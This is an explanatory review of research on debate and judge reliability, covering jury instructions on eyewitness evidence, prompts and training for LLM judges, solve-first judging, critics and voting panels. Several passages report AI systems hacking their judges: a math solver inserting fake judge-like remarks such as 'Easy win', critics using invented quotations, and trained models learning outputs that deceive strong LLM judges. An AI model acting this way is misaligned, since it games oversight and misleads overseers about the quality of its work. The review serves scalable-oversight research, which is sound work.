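Warning a judge about style is much easier than changing the advocates' training. It takes only one sentence in a prompt, or one paragraph in a person's instructions, to tell the judge to disregard confident or polished language. But a warned judge may believe less of everything without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### More doubt or better judgement

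Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right claims and 40% of wrong ones. After a warning about smooth talkers, the judge accepts 65% of right claims and 25% of wrong ones. The warning stops more than a third of the wrong claims that would have got through, but the judge also rejects 15 more of every 100 right claims. With equal numbers of right and wrong claims, accuracy is 70% both before and after the warning, so counting only the wrong claims that got through would make the warning look like a success when accuracy had not improved.

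Psychologists measure discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart, with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right claims accepted) − z(share of wrong claims accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A judge who accepts right and wrong claims equally often has a d′ of 0. In the example, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 before the warning and 0.39 − (−0.67) = 1.06 after it, so the judge tells right claims from wrong ones about as well as before.

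One way to picture this is that each claim makes an impression on the judge, who accepts the claim if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Right claims make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The warning raised the threshold but barely changed the averages.

A higher threshold changes accuracy when right and wrong claims aren't equally common. If three-quarters of the claims are right, the same warning lowers accuracy from 75% to 67.5%. If only a quarter are right, it raises accuracy from 65% to 72.5%. A judge who doesn't know how often the advocates are right can't tell whether the warning will help or hurt. If developers train on the verdicts, the warning doesn't change the incentive to be right, because judges approve right claims 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones with or without it.

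In a debate, extra doubt may have no effect, because the judge has to pick one of the two sides. Suppose the judge rates a polished speech for the wrong answer 7 out of 10 and a plain speech for the right answer 6. If the judge then takes two points off both, the scores are 5 and 4, and the wrong answer still wins. To correct the verdict, the judge would have to mark down only the polished speech, by roughly the amount the polish added.

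### What warnings did to jurors

Courts have warned jurors about unreliable testimony since at least the 1970s, and psychologists have tested the warnings in mock trials. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* says that expert testimony about eyewitnesses may do nothing, make jurors disbelieve all eyewitnesses, or make jurors more sensitive to what separates good identifications from bad ones. In studies from before 1995, expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 cases, but it made them more sensitive in only two of the eight studies that could test for this. A later review, *Can Experts Help Jurors to Evaluate Eyewitness Evidence?* (2011), argues that such testimony should aim to help jurors tell accurate identifications from mistaken ones.

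New Jersey's courts tried to help jurors evaluate eyewitness evidence by having the judge instruct them. The state's Supreme Court had concluded that jurors may not be able to do this well on their own, and in July 2012 the courts released what researchers call the Henderson instruction. The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate a reliable identification. The judge also explains how police can bias a lineup. Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which campaigns against wrongful convictions, predicted that the instruction would "revolutionize the way that juries scrutinize identification evidence".

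Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested this with 335 online participants in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. Each participant watched one of four versions of a murder trial, about 35 minutes long, in which the case depended on one witness who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs. In the strong versions, the officer showing the photographs did not know which one was the suspect, used eight photographs and warned the witness that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak versions, the officer knew who the suspect was, used five photographs, asked leading questions and told the witness afterwards that the choice was right. The judge in the video then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one modelled on Florida's.

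Papailiou and colleagues compare their work with two earlier experiments. Greene used a videotaped trial to test the Telfaire instruction, an older and shorter warning that many courts use. Pawlenko and colleagues had 293 students read about a murder trial and showed some of them 24 slides explaining what makes an identification reliable. None of these trials had a known culprit, so discrimination here means convicting more often on a strong identification than on a weak one. The d′ values below are calculated from the published conviction rates.

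| Experiment | Guidance to jurors | Guilty, strong identification (%) | Guilty, weak identification (%) | Gap (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No warning | 41 | 3 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30 | about 30 | about 0 | about 0 |
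| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides | 55 | 16 | 39 | 1.1 |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions, but it reduced them about as much for strong identifications as for weak ones (p = 0.84 for a difference between the two effects). Greene's jurors did even worse, acquitting almost everyone after the warning, although they had been good at telling strong identifications from weak ones.

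Jurors in the New Jersey experiment who heard the new instruction rated their understanding of it at about 5.5 out of 6. They may have understood that eyewitnesses can be wrong but not connected the advice about lineups with what they had seen the officer do.

Each version had only 80 to 88 jurors, so the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 16 points. The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, though not one as large as the slides produced. It also tested the instruction as a whole, and it varied how the police ran the lineup but not how sure the witness was, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the sentence about confidence made jurors rely less on confidence.

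Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, found even less effect. They assigned 452 people to 20 versions of a videotaped trial, which varied how well the witness had seen the crime, how the police had run the identification, and whether jurors received instructions or heard an expert. No version of the instructions changed the verdicts. Expert testimony lowered convictions whatever the quality of the evidence. Even without instructions or an expert, jurors convicted less often after a poor identification procedure, but neither form of help made them take account of how well the witness had seen the crime. With about 23 people per version, small effects would have been hard to detect. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, found that the instruction made jurors more sceptical of the identification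 in general but did not change their verdicts.

Instructions can work better than this. In the dissertation *Sensitizing Jurors*, Jones modified the Henderson instruction and found that the new version did more than the original to make jurors sensitive to how well the witness had seen the crime. It worked whether jurors evaluated the evidence before or after reaching a verdict. The slides also worked, though Papailiou and colleagues doubt that courts would readily show them. Jurors who saw the slides convicted more often on strong evidence and less often on weak evidence, a pattern that general distrust of witnesses could not have produced.

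*Keep It Simple*, a set of three experiments on eyewitness confidence, is the research closest to the problem of confident advocates. A witness's confidence immediately after identifying a suspect is a sign of guilt, but confidence much later in the courtroom is not. In the first experiment, people thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when either kind of confidence was high. In the other two, parts of the Henderson instruction reduced the effect of courtroom confidence on people's estimates of guilt, and a simple directive from an expert reduced it further. These people learned which kind of confidence to discount. If they had been told only to ignore confidence, they would have had to discard the useful kind too.

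An LLM judge or a human rater told to "ignore style" gets much less guidance than these jurors did. The New Jersey instruction lists facts a juror can look for, such as how many photographs the police used. A general warning about style leaves the judge to work out which features of an argument are style, which side uses them and how much they have affected the judge's opinion.

### Judges who noticed the manipulation

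Even judges who look for manipulation may not find it. Liu and colleagues asked the judges of their detective-story debates, after the verdicts, whether they had noticed any biased debating, defined as style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a verdict. Of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some, compared with 49% of the 72 who had read a plain one.

Only 88 of the 297 judges (30%) named the side that the researchers had manipulated, and some of those may have guessed. Only 33 also identified the type of manipulation. Extra length was the easiest type to spot, and 21% of judges named both the side and the type when it was used, compared with about 8% for each of the other three types.

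The judges who named the manipulated side were less likely to have voted for it:

| Judge's answer after the verdict | Judges | Voted for the manipulated side | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the manipulated side | 88 | 48% | 52% |
| Did not name it | 209 | 63% | 51% |

The difference in votes is significant (p = 0.014), but it is a correlation and doesn't establish that spotting a manipulation helps people resist it. Liu and colleagues did not control which judges noticed the manipulation, and they asked about it only after the verdict. A judge who has just voted against a side has a reason to remember its arguments as biased, so the vote may have influenced the answer. Grouped by vote, the same data show that 37% of the judges who voted against the manipulated side later named it as the biased one, compared with 24% of those who voted for it. Some judges may also have read more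 carefully, and so both noticed the manipulation and resisted it.

A vague suspicion of bias did not help judges. Those who reported bias somewhere in a manipulated debate voted for the manipulated side 63% of the time, compared with 53% for those who reported none, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.10). If noticing bias helps at all, the judge probably has to know which side to discount, as in the example of the polished speech and the plain one.

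The manipulation helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so resisting it would not have raised average accuracy. The equal accuracy of the two groups therefore does not show that noticing the manipulation was useless. Accuracy would improve only if the manipulation were more common on the wrong side, or if the debates contained better evidence.

Knowing about a bias beforehand made no clear difference. Judges rated their familiarity with the kind of bias in their debate from 1 to 7, and each additional point multiplied the odds of voting for the manipulated side by 1.00, which is no change. But the 95% interval is 0.87 to 1.14 per point, so the odds at the top of the scale could be anywhere from less than half to more than double those at the bottom. Judges also rated themselves, and people who call themselves familiar with jargon or fallacies may not be good at spotting them.

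Liu and colleagues warned none of the judges beforehand, so they did not test whether a warning works. But nearly half of the judges of plain debates thought they saw bias, which suggests that a warning to look for it could lead many people to mark down honest speakers.

### Prompts for LLM judges

Developers can test instructions on LLM judges much more cheaply than on people. In the April 2026 comparison described earlier, Soumik gave five LLM judges pairs of chatbot responses and measured how often their verdicts matched human votes. The judges answered a minimal prompt and then four alternatives:

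- **Rubric.** The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and then gives a verdict.
- **Step-by-step analysis.** The judge has to analyse the responses before giving a verdict.
- **Position swap.** The judge sees the pair twice, in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.
- **Combined.** The judge uses the rubric and the step-by-step analysis together, with the pair in both orders.

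As Soumik describes them, none of these prompts told the judge to ignore style. The table gives the change in agreement with human votes, in percentage points, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations.

| Judge | Agreement with minimal prompt (%) | Rubric | Step-by-step | Position swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | +2.0 | +7.3 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
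| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +4.7 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

With 20 comparisons, about one should reach p < 0.05 by chance even if no prompt has any effect, so Soumik corrected for the number of tests. Two gains survived, both from the combined prompt: 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. (The paper's abstract counts a third, Claude's gain from step-by-step analysis. The p-value for that gain is 0.004 on one test and 0.0009 on another, and the threshold for the third-smallest p-value is about 0.0028.)

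A judge can agree with human votes and still be wrong, and its agreement rate also depends on how often it declares a tie. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, while Gemini Flash called only 17 ties with the minimal prompt and 65 with the combined one. Some of Gemini Flash's gain may therefore come from declaring more ties rather than from being less swayed by style. More frequent ties can't explain Claude's gain, since its ties fell from 98 to 50.

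Soumik's other benchmark, LLMBar, pairs a clearly better response with one that has superficial appeal, which is closer to a debate between a plain right answer and a polished wrong one. The combined prompt, which had done best on MT-Bench, made three of the five judges worse on LLMBar, including Llama, which fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. This was largely because the prompt showed each pair in both orders. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, it counts as a tie, which is wrong when one response is clearly better.

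Step-by-step analysis did best on these pairs. It raised Claude from 74% to 87% and the other four judges by 0 to 4 points. Claude's gain remained significant after correction. On MT-Bench, the same prompt had cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14, so part of the 13-point gain may come from Claude choosing a winner where it had previously called a tie.

A prompt can also reduce the influence of one style cue on a judge while increasing that of another. Soumik had the judges compare the same content in plain text and in Markdown, and scored their preference from −1 (always plain) to +1 (always Markdown). Step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it also shifted Claude's and GPT-4o's preferences towards longer answers. The combined prompt raised Claude's Markdown score to 0.73, even though it brought Claude's verdicts closest to human votes.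 Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging or telling judges to ignore them, but did not test such an instruction.

### A judge told to ignore persuasive language

In the experiments that trained a model to solve mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues told their judge to be objective and to "Ignore persuasive language." This line appears in all three versions of the judge's prompt, which cover a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with both a critique and a rebuttal. The last version also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the arguments.

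The prompts also gave more specific warnings. When there was a critic, the judge was told that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. All three versions warned that the solver might cite nonexistent results, and told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it.

The solver trained without a critic still hacked this judge, partly by impersonating it. In one problem, the solver had to count the possible orders in which a secretary, who types letters from the top of a pile, could type the remaining letters after lunch. It assumed that the last letter always arrives after lunch and is typed next, but that letter could have been typed in the morning or arrived later in the afternoon. The solver added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", using the prompt's name for the critic, and "Easy win". The judge accepted the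 wrong answer and wrote that the reasoning was sound. The argument looked plausible, so the judge might have missed the mistake even without those remarks, but the instruction to be objective didn't lead it to treat them as a warning sign.

The instruction may have been too narrow to cover the tricks the solver learned. Neither a fake comment from the judge nor an unjustified shortcut in a proof is persuasive language in the usual sense, so a judge could follow the instruction exactly and still accept both. Adding a line for each trick would help only with tricks the developer had already found.

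Critics also swayed judges despite the instruction, using invented quotations with the weakened judge and long critiques before there was a word limit. The weakened judge's prompt seems to have differed from the standard one only in its final directions on how to respond. Unlike the instruction, the word limit worked without relying on the judge to recognise anything.

The instruction was not enough to protect the judge, but these results don't show whether it had any effect. Kenton and colleagues report no run without it, so it may have delayed the hacking, made no difference or made the judge slightly too strict. To find out, one could train a solver against the same judge with and without the instruction, and count how many right and wrong answers the judge accepts in each case.

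## Training judges and changing how they reach a verdict

Telling a judge to ignore style does not explain how to do it. Developers can instead train the judge on examples or feedback, or change the procedure so that the verdict depends less on an argument's style.

### Practice, feedback and selection for human judges

The judges in the science fiction debates got far more feedback than most human raters do. After every debate, Michael and colleagues showed the judge the correct answer and had everyone fill in a feedback form about the session. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score. Before judges settled on a probability, a bar graph showed, for each answer, the score they would get if it were correct. The researchers wanted judges to learn quickly from their mistakes, so that the experiment would come close to showing how debate works between skilled players. They acknowledge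 that a deployed system may not be able to give such feedback, because nobody may know the correct answer.

Even after all this practice, judges sometimes ended the session too early. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. A judge who switches after one striking speech and then stops gives the other side no chance to reply to it. Requiring one more round after any change of mind would prevent this without any training.

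Khan and colleagues had their judges practise on seven batches of questions over five weeks before the test phase, and reduced the pool from 30 judges to 21. Each remaining judge then received 47 test questions over four weeks. The researchers gave no feedback during the test phase, to limit further learning.

Neither experiment shows that training makes judges rely less on style, because neither compared trained judges with untrained ones or varied the style of the arguments. Removing less accurate judges can also look like learning, because it raises the average even if nobody has improved. For example, if 21 judges are right 80% of the time and nine are right 65% of the time, the whole pool averages 75.5%, and dropping the nine raises the average to 80%.

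Practice may also have taught these judges things that apply only to this kind of debate. For instance, they could have learned to trust the highlighted quotations because the software had verified them. That would raise their accuracy here but not in debates without verified quotations.

In a controlled test, a randomly chosen half of the judges would receive feedback, and then all of them would judge debates in which the right and wrong sides use a style equally often. If the training works, the trained judges should favour that style less than the untrained judges do, and be at least as accurate in plain debates. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Sah and colleagues, in which an adviser's confidence had no significant effect on people who learned the true answer after each estimate. But those people learned how accurate one particular adviser was, whereas a judge who meets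 a new advocate in every debate would need to learn something that applies across advocates.

### Training pairs that separate style from quality

Developers can teach a model judge that general lesson by choosing its training examples. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. If the better response is usually also the more polished one, the model can't learn from those pairs which quality people were rewarding.

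In a simplified model, the probability that the judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aq + bs))

Here q is A's advantage in quality, s is A's advantage in polish, and a and b are the weights the judge gives to each. Suppose that in every training pair the better response is also the more polished one, so q and s are both 1. The data then determine only the sum a + b. A judge with a = 2 and b = 0 relies only on quality, and one with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 relies mostly on polish, but both prefer the better response 88% of the time. When the better response is the less polished one (s = −1), the first judge still prefers it 88% of the time, but the second prefers it only 27% of the time.

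Adding pairs that present the same content in two styles solves this problem. If the labels favour each style equally often, the model can fit them only by setting b to 0. Labels that always favour the plainer version would make b negative, and the judge would learn to mark down polished answers even when they are right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this idea to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They trained preference models on artificial pairs of responses designed to counter the models' bias towards these features. Before training, the models and people differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points in how often they preferred the response with more of a feature. After training, they differed by 10.0 points. The models' overall disagreement with human preferences fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

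The training therefore removed about half of the excess preference for these features. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people can be drawn to style too. Like a warning in a prompt, such pairs cover only the cues a developer already knows about.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Jayarao and colleagues compared the same small model, Qwen 3 4B, with and without this step. Besides padding responses, they added misleading remarks to the prompt and measured the judge's consistency:

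| Change to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses reversed | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Irrelevant remark, such as that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Label naming one author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Reasoning helped least with the labels, and on the hardest chat questions the score with labels fell slightly, from 85.7 to 83.7. The figures combine the expert label with the names of two models, so they do not show how much reasoning protects a judge from claims of expertise.

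The extra reasoning took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples took seven to nine times as much and helped less on most tasks. But reasoning helps only if the model already has some ability. The smallest model in the comparison, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on fewer than half of the hardest chat questions with or without reasoning, which is no better than guessing.

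These tests used fixed sets of responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another model trains on the judge's scores. They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used those judges to train three other models and had gpt-oss-120b score those models' responses.

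On fixed responses, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the larger model almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3. But every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. The judge's scores for the model's responses rose towards the maximum, while the larger model's scores for them fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed this, and giving the judge a list of criteria written by the larger model for each request didn't prevent it either.

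Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the larger model, but they did so by learning to write outputs that deceived strong LLM judges, including one that was not used in training.

The high scores are hard to interpret because the judge that set the standard of quality could itself be fooled. The small judges had learned by imitating the larger model's written reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the models that learned from those judges no longer scored well with the larger model. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before its score led to worse hacking than one that wrote about 200.

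### Solving the problem first

A judge that reads a plausible solution and then looks for reasons to accept or reject it may follow the solution's reasoning, even if it reasons at length. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a judge does better when it works out its own answer before using the one it has to assess.

Qwen3 4B answered school-level mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its own answers without seeing the answer key, which Zhou kept to measure the results, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

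The new wrong answers also fooled other judges. After training, a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57%. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, which ties the effect to the reward.

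Style in the narrow sense was not the main cause. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training looked like correct solutions, with a clean layout but faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. The table gives the share of wrong answers it accepted after the training:

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
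|---|---|
| Assesses the answer it is shown | 89 |
| Recomputes the answer, with an instruction to reject if unsure | 71.9 |
| Writes its own answer first, with the other answer visible | 1.2 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the other answer | 1.0 |

The first three rows come from a sample of 128 questions, so 1.2% is only one or two answers. The last row comes from the full test of 1,319 questions, where the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers. Telling the judge to recompute had much less effect than making it write down its own answer before comparing.

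The improvement follows from the rule for accepting an answer. The judge accepts only if the answer matches its own, so it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If the judge works independently,

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2%, because two wrong answers seldom agree. These rates imply that about one in six of its errors matched the answer it was judging. The judge told to recompute accepted 71.9%, far above the limit, so it cannot have been working independently of the answer it saw.

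For the training reward, Zhou also used the verdicts of a judge that solved the problems without seeing the answers. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented hacking, but the trained model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The opportunity for hacking was unusually large here, because the model got so many problems wrong. If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and h the share of right answers it accepts, then

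acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − a(1 − h)

The judge can overstate the model's success by at most 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit was 80 points, and the judge overstated the model's success by 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the judge overstated its success by only 9 points after training.

Solving first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and picked one that the judge approved. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters approved the chosen programs 59 percentage points more often than they actually worked. Making this judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the same step narrowed the gap from 38 points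 to 23.

This requirement is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, where the judge usually can't answer the question alone. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems but failed to use that ability when judging answers, which were right 20% of the time.

The method also discards whatever the judge could have learned from the arguments. Under a strict rule of accepting only its own first answer, a judge that is right with probability s on a two-choice question would accept right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability 1 − s. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time without arguments, so the rule would have kept them there, well below the accuracy they reached after a debate.

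Committing to an answer offers less protection without the strict rule. Rahman and colleagues' judges stated their view of each COVID-19 claim before the session, but about half of those who began with the right answer abandoned it after talking to a consultant who argued for the wrong one. Zhou's method works best where a judge can solve a small part of the problem, such as one calculation, and check for an exact match, which a judgement about policy doesn't allow.

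### Checking a critic's claims or taking its word

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a specific objection to a proposed solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether judges do this. One model proposes a solution, and another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The critic isn't assigned a side, so it can agree with a correct solution. A weaker judge then sees the problem, the solution and the discussion, and decides whether the solution is right.

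The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. For example, if 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing of debater and judge:

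| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
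| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

A single critique was about as useful as a full debate. In the pairings where debate helped on programming and logic, it helped mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The number of right solutions they rejected changed little.

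On mathematics, judges did worse in all three pairings after the solution's author defended it at length. The researchers read transcripts and found that these defences led judges to agree with wrong solutions. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat the one-sided defence by 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic seems to have done little more than undo the harm from the defence, and a developer could avoid that harm by not letting the author argue.

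A commenter on the post pointed out that choosing macro-F1 could have favoured debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more balanced proportions. The researchers replied with other measures, and debate also had an advantage in plain accuracy, so the gains are not just a product of the measure. That advantage was about 11 points for both pairings on the logic puzzles, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on programming, and 1.5 to 5 points on mathematics.

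The researchers attribute the failures to how judges treated the critic. Where debate didn't help on programming, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in those pairings also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarised it. When they did check, they made basic arithmetic mistakes.

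Even the more successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's word. The larger Qwen pair gained from debate, but its judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that judges are probably "just rubber stamping", although the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves. Part of the drop may be due to problem difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would also do worse alone. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots.

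A more direct test would give the critic false objections to present, vary how confident or technical they sound, and measure how often the judge checks them. A judge that can recalculate the disputed step, and does so, should reject a false objection however it is worded.

### Using several judges

Another option is to combine verdicts, so that other judges can outvote one judge's mistake. Carro and colleagues tried this with human and model judges, using questions on ten technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

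Debate raised the accuracy of 92 individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, but the consultant raised the group's average confidence from 57 to 73.

To study voting, the researchers later sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The judges in a group never discussed their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it under simple majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting.

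Each judge's vote was weighted by how confident they said they felt after the debate, so one judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two with a confidence of 40 each. Weighted voting had the highest figure of any method in the experiment, but it beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72, which is too few to show that the weights helped.

Most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Voting can then increase the accuracy of judges who are already right more often than not. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

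p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right 65% of the time. But if a persuasive style lowers each judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority would be right only 43% of the time. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but a style that appeals to all the judges leads them to the same mistake. Carro and colleagues did not vary style, so their results do not show how well a panel resists a persuasive one.

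Weighting votes by confidence is also risky because confident judges are not always more accurate. In these debates they were, with accuracy of 61% across all individual judgements and 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75. But in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and weighting their votes more heavily would not have helped. After a consultancy, the weights could mostly reflect how reassuring the consultant was.

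Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human verdicts. Groups that talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% accuracy to 62.2%.

None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of LLM judges over the whole procedure. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy under weighted voting rose from 52.5% before the debate to 55.3% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. A judge that disagreed with the other two was more likely to give in when it was right than when it was wrong.

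These accuracies are low partly because the researchers told some judges in each panel to begin with a true belief about the subject and the others with a false one. The results may therefore be weak evidence about how models judge without assigned beliefs. Results for single models tested that way varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

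Discussion did help one kind of panel, made up of seven judges drawn from five different models. After these judges discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Their accuracy before reading the debate was 61.3%, so the net gain from reading and discussing it was only 3 points. The judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those backgrounds from the effect of mixing models.
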